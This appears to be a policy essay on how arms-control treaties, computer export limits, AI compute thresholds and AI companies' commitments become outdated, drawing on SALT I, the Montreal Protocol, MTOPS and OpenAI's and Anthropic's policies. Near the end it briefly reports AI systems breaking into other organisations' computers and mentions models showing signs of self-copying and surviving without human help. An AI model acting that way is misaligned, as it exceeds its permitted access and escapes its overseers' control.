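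Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They can imagine only remote alternatives, such as Stalin dying in late 1945 and more accommodating successors taking over. They add that even if the two sides had reached an agreement, it might soon have broken down as international relations or domestic politics changed. An intermediate development would then have defeated the agreement, but this is conjecture because no treaty was ever made.

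The history is still relevant to AI because it shows that officials in the one country with a decisive technology can seriously propose giving it up, and that a radical plan can become official policy within a year. Such support can also be shallow. Baruch and his team backed control only on terms that required no substantial American compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so they draw lessons more from how people reasoned and bargained than from the final result. For example, overconfident American officials underestimated Soviet industry and Soviet access to uranium, and many were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

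Researchers draw different conclusions from the episode. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviets rejected the plan because they believed it would cement American dominance, while Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control. The problem of sequence could return under the MIRI draft treaty, which allows bombing as a last resort. A government might worry that declaring its chip clusters would give its rivals a list of targets, as Stalin's government worried about its own sites. Under the draft, both powers would at least declare their clusters, whereas the survey of 1946 would have hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States.

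### SALT I and the multiplying warheads

By the late 1960s both superpowers had over a thousand long-range nuclear missiles. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969, and in May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first round, known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. An interim agreement, meant to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller one, froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes.

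Launchers were attractive to limit because satellites could count silos and watch shipyards, but satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. This mattered little while each missile could hit only one target, but engineers were then introducing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). After a MIRV missile's main rockets burn out, a small manoeuvring stage releases the warheads one at a time on different courses, so one missile can destroy several targets far apart.

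The table counts warheads that can be aimed separately. Some older missiles carried a cluster of warheads that all fell on one target, and each cluster counts as one warhead.

| Force | Date | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| American silos and submarines | Early 1970, before MIRVs | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| American silos and submarines | Late 1970s | 1,710 | About 7,270 |
| Soviet silos | 1972, including silos under construction | About 1,600 | About 1,600 |
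| Soviet silos | Mid-1980s | About 1,400 | About 6,400 |

By the late 1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines with about ten each. Together they carried about 6,610 warheads, and the other 664 missiles could hit one target each. The same number of launchers could hit more than four times as many targets as before. Some of this growth came before May 1972. The Soviet increase came later and continued after the agreement expired in 1977, when both governments said they would keep observing its limits.

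The negotiators had good reason to expect MIRVs. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968, more than a year before the talks began, and started putting them in silos in June 1970. The two sides had discussed a ban in Vienna that spring. The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. This suited them because they had not yet tested a MIRV, and the Americans had no way to check what Soviet factories produced. Each side rejected the other's offer, and the 1972 agreement did not limit MIRVs.

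The American armed forces also wanted MIRVs. They saw them as a cheap way to cover more targets and expected them to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence. The ABM Treaty removed much of the second reason, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about their consequences.

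SALT I therefore fails the test's second question, whether a later development falsified the assumption, because its drafters already knew in 1972 that launchers were becoming a poor measure of striking power. The size of the new Soviet missiles came closest to being a surprise. The SS-19, which carried six warheads, went into silos built for a much smaller missile. But the Americans had seen this gap in the treaty. They had asked for a tighter definition of a "heavy" missile, failed to get it, and issued a statement of their own view that did not bind the Soviet Union.

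It's also debatable whether SALT I failed. If its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from building more silos while talks continued, it succeeded. Others hoped for more, including Clement Zablocki, who chaired the House subcommittee that commissioned Wu's study. In August 1972 he wrote in the study's foreword that the end of the arms competition might be in sight, though he expected a lot to depend on the next round of talks. Judged by that hope, the freeze was a disappointment, because the competition moved from launchers to warheads.

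The years before the agreement better illustrate an intermediate development. A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to verify, since each side could track the other's missiles in the air. Once a country has tested a type of missile with MIRVs, its rival has to assume that every missile of that type carries them, and only intrusive inspection can show otherwise. SALT II, signed in 1979, adopted this assumption as its counting rule. Each successful American test from 1968 to 1970 therefore made a simple ban less useful, even as the governments prepared to negotiate. An earlier proposal might still have failed, because the armed forces would have opposed it, but the ban would have been much easier to verify.

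Later treaties tried to correct the omission by limiting MIRVs, but politics interfered. SALT II would have capped the number of missiles with MIRVs. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. The invasion ended its immediate prospects, but many senators had already opposed it, so it might have failed anyway. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Russia had made its ratification conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty, and abandoned START II in June 2002, a day after the American withdrawal from that treaty became final. This is a fairly clear case of a later political decision defeating an arms control measure, although START II had already gone nine years without entering into force.

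### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries promised to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1999 and to freeze production and use of three related chemicals called halons. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

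The negotiators settled on these cuts before they knew whether halving was enough. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers still disagreed about its cause. Within about six months of the signing, aircraft measurements and a major scientific review had linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs and related chemicals. Scientists also realized that chlorine would keep building up under the agreed cuts.

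This complicates the attribution test, which treats an assumption that was false from the start as a drafting mistake. The belief that halving would be enough was already false in 1987, since the chemistry did not change afterwards. But nobody could have proved it false then, so blaming the drafters would be unfair. The intermediate development was a change in what people knew. A rigid treaty would have failed to protect the ozone layer even if every country had complied.

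The Montreal Protocol helped its parties adapt by requiring them to review its controls at least every four years and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. One panel now assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and a third the available technologies and their costs. Engineers from the affected industries sit on the third panel and its committees, so governments can learn which uses of a chemical already have a workable substitute and which need more time. Officials would find this hard to learn alone, and companies negotiating with a regulator have reason to exaggerate how hard it is to switch.

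The other feature is a procedure called adjustment, which lets the parties agree at a meeting to deeper or faster cuts in a chemical the Protocol already controls. They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under a rule agreed in 1990, that majority must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. About six months after formal notice, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no legislature has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

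The parties used these powers quickly. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 instead of halving them. In Copenhagen two years later, they moved the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Those countries had to stop making CFCs, apart from a few exempted uses, three years before the original treaty would have required them to halve production.

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, which became standard in car air conditioners, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced has several times that warming effect, so the switch itself reduced the damage to the climate. But demand for cooling was growing fast, especially in hot countries that were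 getting richer, and projections suggested that unrestricted HFCs might add as much as half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100.

The adjustment procedure could not deal with this because HFCs were not on the Protocol's list. The island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009. India and several other countries replied that HFCs didn't damage the ozone layer and belonged in the climate negotiations, and they worried about the cost of alternatives. Governments took seven years to agree. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 requires industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut them by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group that includes India and the Gulf states has until 2047 to cut them by 85 percent. The amendment took effect in 2019 and now has about 175 parties.

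The Montreal Protocol's aim of saving the ozone layer never depended on HFCs being good for the climate, and it would have remained within reach even if the Kigali Amendment had failed. Scientists knew by about 1990 that HFCs were greenhouse gases. This side effect grew until governments decided to deal with it, which they could do through the Protocol's existing panels and meetings.

The Montreal Protocol survived partly because it had advantages besides its procedures, and a clumsier treaty might have done well with them too. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Countries that stayed out faced limits on trade with members, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries for the cost of switching. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that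 emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Three famous cases can't show how often intermediate developments defeat treaties. Writers on AI return to the Baruch Plan because it was ambitious and to the Montreal Protocol because it worked. A larger sample would have to include treaties that lasted without incident and forgotten proposals that governments dropped early. The three cases are better evidence that governments can comply with an agreement's terms while the danger it was meant to limit grows, as both superpowers did under SALT I, and that they can agree in advance to be bound by stricter rules they haven't seen yet, as they did in the Montreal Protocol.

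An adjustment procedure copied from the Montreal Protocol would have to run much faster to keep up with AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed for a given capability falls 81-fold in the four years allowed between the Protocol's reviews, and almost 2,200-fold in the seven years between the first proposal on HFCs and the Kigali Amendment. Adjustment clauses in AI rules would need to cover new methods as well as new numerical limits.

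AI also resembles nuclear weapons in that governments value it for their security, and that concern made nuclear agreements hard to reach. In 1946 and again in 1970, each superpower favoured terms that would preserve its own position or help it catch up. CFCs had no such security value, so countries negotiating the Montreal Protocol did not have to fear conquest by a rival that had more of them. A well-designed review procedure would not remove that fear in the case of AI.

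In some ways, nuclear negotiators had an easier task than AI negotiators would. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled early atomic research, whereas private companies do most AI development, and that nuclear tests are easier to detect from outside. They also think that additional nuclear weapons become less valuable once a country has enough to survive an attack and retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which further gains matter less. But they observe that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and have less directly opposed interests. They wrote in 2021, and their judgment about opposed interests depends on how the rivalry between the United States and China develops.

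Missile launchers are probably most comparable to chips. Inspectors can find large data centres, much as satellites could count silos, but they can't see from outside how much capability a developer gets from each computing operation. The SALT I limit on launchers held for years, while the average number of targets each American launcher could threaten quadrupled. Export limits on supercomputers are an even closer precedent, because officials had to choose a number for computing power itself.

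## Why do rules based on computing power become outdated?

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. Officials set the speed limit in MTOPS, the millions of operations a machine could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so officials kept raising it. Several AI laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. These laws count the total operations in a training run rather than operations per second, but both kinds of rule assume that a high number identifies the few machines or models that deserve attention.

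### The export limits on fast computers

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, traces the successive limits. From 1996 the government sorted countries into tiers by risk. The later rows of the table give the limits for the tier that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Highest MTOPS allowed without a licence |
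|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling every year. Without these increases, the controls would have become unworkable. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1992 limit companies would have needed a licence to export any of them. The fastest ran at about sixty times that limit.

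Raising the limit could not deal with clustering, in which people connect many ordinary computers to work on one problem. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000. No single machine in such a cluster needed a licence. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a country the controls covered. But clusters lacked a manufacturer's software, so staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a purpose-built machine.

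Stanford researchers told the Commerce and Defense departments in 1995 that the MTOPS measure had become a poor benchmark. By April 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and CSIS, a Washington think tank, had all called for abolishing it, partly because it did not measure how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. President Clinton agreed in January 2001 that the controls had no meaningful standard, but kept them because a defence law required them. The government did not replace MTOPS until 2006.

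Raising the limit did not make the computers below it any less useful for weapons. Lockheed's F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its time, was designed with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. A 2001 Energy Department report judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control. The increases therefore kept the licensing system manageable but sacrificed much of its purpose.

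Some increases also came too early. The White House justified the limit of 190,000 by predicting that servers of that power would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten in May 2002 and found that only one was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it independently. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had similarly criticized the 1996 increase for relying on the Stanford study, which GAO thought lacked evidence for its claim that nobody could control these computers.

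The United States also raised its limit in 2002 without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated such controls. The other members' limit was still 28,000, so for a time American companies could sell machines that their foreign competitors needed a licence to export. The other members agreed to 190,000 that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

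A measure called weighted teraflops replaced MTOPS. It counts trillions of operations per second and adjusts for the type of processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules. The White House said the new measure was easier to calculate and better at distinguishing specialised machines from ordinary ones. Officials still had to choose a limit, and they set it at 0.75 weighted teraflops. The agencies had not documented their reasons for choosing that number, according to GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed a licence with extensive conditions since 2002 could go to China, India or Russia without a licence. Governments agreed in December 2009 to raise this limit too, according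 to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

Faster processors and clustering were intermediate developments that would have made any fixed limit outdated. The end of the Cold War and computer companies' desire for sales also influenced the limits officials chose. A letter from an industry coalition started the process that led to the 2002 increase. Even with slower technical progress, the government might have relaxed the rules, though probably by less.

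### The AI thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters that had fast networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and American states later adopted the order's threshold of 10^26.

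| Rule | Training compute above | Effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | In force, though legislators have delayed other parts of the Act |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |
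| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | National rules for developers | A bill, which one of its sponsors is revising |

The state laws also depend on a company's size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same figure for California and New York. Skadden adds that New York covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs, a condition that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI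 Systems* does not mention.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the same 10^26 threshold for the federal bill. OpenAI has described the three state laws as the beginnings of "a de facto national framework". A common threshold makes compliance easier for companies that work in several states, but if 10^26 becomes a poor guide to danger, all the laws that use it will weaken at the same time.

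### Why training compute stops predicting capability

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximation for the compute needed to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

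The formula counts operations but doesn't measure how well the developer used them. For instance, developers once trained very large models on comparatively little text. The Chinchilla scaling laws then showed that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same compute, C. Better training data and model designs have similar effects, and together these improvements raise algorithmic efficiency.

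Even when methods don't change, compute predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) fairly well, but it predicts success at a particular task less well. The relation between loss and task success is often S-shaped. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's success rate is 1/(1 + e^(−20(2 − L))), where L is its loss. At a loss of 2.2 it succeeds about 2 percent of the time, at 2.0 half the time, and at 1.8 about 98 percent of the time. Another task's curve might be steep at a much lower loss. A single compute threshold therefore can't mark the point at which models become dangerous at every task, and a modest gain in efficiency can greatly raise the success rate on a task if the model is near the steep part of that task's curve.

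Inference compute further weakens the link between training compute and capability because it can improve a model's performance after training has ended. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential methods, in which a model reasons at greater length, from parallel ones, in which it produces many answers and a person or program selects the best. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, making 50 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, with no additional training compute.

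Game-playing systems showed this effect before language models did. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was far stronger when it could search through possible moves than when it played the first move its network suggested. But the gains from extra inference compute are limited. The calculation above assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a computer program that either runs or crashes but hard for an untested chemical recipe. Repeated attempts also often share the same mistake. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain of the same size needs several times more compute, and the user must use that much compute again for every new problem.

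Developers can also build on existing models, either by training them further or through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire abilities that would have taken far more compute to learn from raw text. A law that counts only the last training run misses the compute that produced those abilities. Illinois partly deals with this by counting compute from the original training run and any material modifications to an earlier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It is less clear how this would apply to a student trained from scratch, since the student is not a modified version of its teacher.

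### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀(r) years. The table applies this to a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations.

| Yearly fall | Time until 10^25 is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
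| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The threefold rate is the 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite earlier studies for a range of roughly two- to sixfold. A legislature that revises its threshold every two years would be early at the low end of that range and late at the high end. Sixtyfold is a deliberately extreme case, ten times the top of the range. After three years at that rate, 16 H100 chips could finish the job in about eight hours. Such a rate might hold briefly for some abilities, but it is hard to believe it could last for years across all of them.

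These rates are averages, so they hide sudden jumps. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold cut in pre-training to reasoning methods, equal to about two years of steady progress at the threefold rate. The averages also describe general language ability. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an ability such as helping to design a pathogen, which may depend more on specialised data than on general methods.

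The New York and Illinois laws will take effect more than three years after Biden's October 2023 order. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls two- to sixfold a year, a capability that required 10^26 operations at the time of the order will by then require less than an eighth of that, and possibly less than a two-hundredth. If the states chose 10^26 to catch that capability, their threshold was out of date before they adopted it. But they may have wanted only to cover the few companies with the largest training runs, and the threshold could still do that.

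At a panel in December 2026, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a federal proposal to restrict state AI laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The third column of the table suggests that this is only a slight exaggeration.

### When a threshold covers too many models

Developers keep using more compute for training, even as efficiency gains reduce the compute that a given capability needs. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a similar figure, a doubling about every six months. At those rates, frontier training runs would reach a threshold ten times higher than the largest current run in about a year and a half. Less advanced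 developers would pass it later. By mid-2025, dozens of models were above the MIRI draft's upper threshold.

Under an outdated threshold, a regulator with a small staff may spend its time on models well behind the frontier that people have used for years without serious harm. Companies with no dangerous products have to pay for assessments. Ansari reports that, for reasons like these, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

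Legislators have a reason to raise a threshold as training runs grow and a reason to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Which reason matters more depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators worry about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how many other models have it. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2027 will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2023, so having more models above the threshold may simply mean there is more to worry about. If legislators worry about unfamiliar abilities that nobody has had time to study, they should concentrate on the newest and most capable models, and can raise the threshold once experience has shown the older ones to be safe.

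Officials raised the MTOPS limit on computer exports because fast computers had become common, although the controls were meant to keep rivals from doing weapons work that slower computers could already do. To avoid the same mistake, AI regulators who raise a threshold should have evidence that the newly exempt models are harmless, which the number of such models doesn't provide.

Revenue tests like those in the state laws reduce the burden on small companies without changing the compute threshold. Under these tests, a small company that trained a dangerous model would face lighter duties than a large one, at least until its revenue grew.

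### Can a threshold work as a first filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that a threshold only has to select models for closer inspection. *Beyond Training* takes roughly this position, calling thresholds useful for identifying potentially capable models but insufficient as a system of governance. Some people defended MTOPS in much the same way, arguing that an imperfect benchmark was better than none and that officials could adjust it.

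This defence works well against the complaint that a threshold covers too many models, because inspectors can examine a harmless model and clear it. The burden on its developer in the meantime depends on what the law requires. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A developer that has to publish a safety framework for a harmless model loses some time and money. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a developer could not train a model above the upper threshold at all, so wrongly covering a harmless model would be far more serious.

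The defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody inspects them. Suppose ten models have a dangerous ability, and inspectors detect it nine times out of ten. If all ten models are above the threshold, inspectors will find nine on average. If gains in efficiency leave only four above it, they will find 3.6 on average, and even perfect tests would find only four. The regulator would need some other way to learn about the remaining six.

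The export controls are a fair test of the idea because they also worked as a filter. Exporters had to apply for a licence to sell a computer above the limit, and officials usually approved the application with conditions on where the machine would be and how the buyer could use it. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. The filter missed clusters because their builders had no reason to apply. The inspections that were supposed to follow often failed as well. By January 2002 about 700 checks on exported computers were outstanding in China, where the government decided when American inspectors could visit. Some of those computers, however, were no longer advanced enough to need checking.

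Regulators applying AI thresholds also depend on developers to report their own compute. Ansari points out that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical method for checking these figures. Cloud companies' billing records could help, since they show which chips a customer used and for how long. But they would not cover a developer with its own data centre, and if a customer split a training run among several providers, each would see only its own part.

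A filter based on compute is most useful if new abilities appear first in the models with the most training compute and reach smaller models later. Inspectors would then see a dangerous ability while only a few companies had it. The pattern has exceptions, probably including GPT-5. Where it holds, regulators have until the ability reaches smaller models to respond.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

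The best measure of that delay is the gap between frontier models and open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. The best open-weight models of any size cannot be further behind than that, since they are at least as capable as the small ones.

Models of this kind can easily fall below every threshold in force. A model with 30 billion parameters, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card once compressed, takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is roughly a third of the European threshold and less than 4% of the American ones.

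If, within a year, such a model matched a frontier model trained with 10^26 operations, the compute needed for that performance would have fallen about 28-fold. That is much faster than the two- to sixfold range. Part of the difference could come from distillation, which lets a small model benefit from compute that someone else has used. Part could be an illusion, because developers may tune small models to do well on the general tests behind the estimate. The lag may also have changed since 2025.

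A regulator that finds a dangerous ability in a new frontier model should expect people to be running something similar on their own computers about a year later, if that estimate is right. A year is enough time to warn the likely targets and perhaps to fix some of the weaknesses that such a model could exploit. But it is less time than Illinois has allowed between enacting its law in the summer of 2026 and starting audits in 2028.

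## What happened to AI companies' commitments about future systems?

A company can adopt a rule for AI much faster than a legislature can, and drop it just as fast. In 2019 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited what investors could earn if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its partnership with Microsoft came to include a clause that ended some of Microsoft's rights once AGI existed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. By May 2026 the companies had removed or rewritten all three commitments. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later that year, after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers.

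### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it wanted investors' money without giving them control. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could own a stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

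Limiting investors' returns to 100 times their investment makes no difference to most companies, because their investors never come close to that limit. OpenAI designed the limit for a future in which AGI produced enormous wealth. The company expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

Later investors got lower caps, negotiated separately. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. Investors can reach a limit of, say, five times their money if a company merely does well, so the cap became a practical concern for them long before AGI.

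OpenAI also needed far more money than it had in 2019. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. In 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control but give up the profit cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but that it no longer made sense.

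OpenAI adopted its new structure on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The Foundation owns ordinary shares in the corporation. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, with no limit on what investors can earn. The negotiations took 18 months and involved two state attorneys general.

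A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose investors put in $10 billion, their returns are capped at ten times that amount, and the nonprofit receives nothing until investors have been paid the full $100 billion.

| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | $10 billion | $28.6 billion |
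| $135 billion | $35 billion | About $35 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Holding shares leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but far worse off in the extreme case that OpenAI designed the cap for.

If Altman's explanation is right, competition was the intermediate development that led OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' returns. Competition did increase after 2019, but that is a weak reason to remove a cap. If several companies divide the profits from AGI, investors in any one of them are less likely to reach the cap, and they lose less by accepting it.

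The need for capital explains more. The cap depended on investors accepting it, which they did for several years. But OpenAI's spending plans grew from billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and in October 2025 it contracted to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Investors who could supply money on that scale could ask for better terms. OpenAI had foreseen that it would need capital, but apparently not how much.

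OpenAI's cap on investor returns might well have lasted longer if AI had stayed cheaper to develop, so its removal passes the attribution test reasonably well. OpenAI might still have removed the cap eventually, because in 2019 it had reserved the right to change the structure "as the world changes". Nonprofit control survived, at least formally.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft became OpenAI's partner in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years afterwards, a clause in the partnership provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Achieving AGI was therefore a trigger, a condition set in advance that brings a stated action into force. The trigger could work only if someone could tell when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform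 humans at most economically valuable work, but it included no test for whether a system met that definition.

OpenAI and Microsoft kept changing how they would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) collects the official statements and press reports. Under a 2023 agreement that the companies never published, AGI would be reached when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is a poor measure of capability, since a very capable system might earn little if rivals sold something similar.

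In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so a lot of money depended on the panel's decision. On 27 February 2026 the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

Two months later, the two companies replaced the arrangement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. Neither date depends on AGI, and Willison concluded from this that the clause no longer had any effect.

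The attribution test gives a different result here than for the profit cap. The clause assumed the parties could recognise AGI, which nobody had a way to do in 2019 either, so its main weakness was a drafting mistake. The April agreement also looks like an ordinary commercial exchange, in which OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud company and Microsoft got a licence with a fixed end date. Growing revenue probably made both companies less willing to let so much depend on an undefined event, but it only made an existing defect matter more.

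### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level covered more dangerous capabilities and required stricter safeguards. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then have to make the model very hard for criminals or terrorists to steal, and could not release it until experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic planned to work out the higher levels later.

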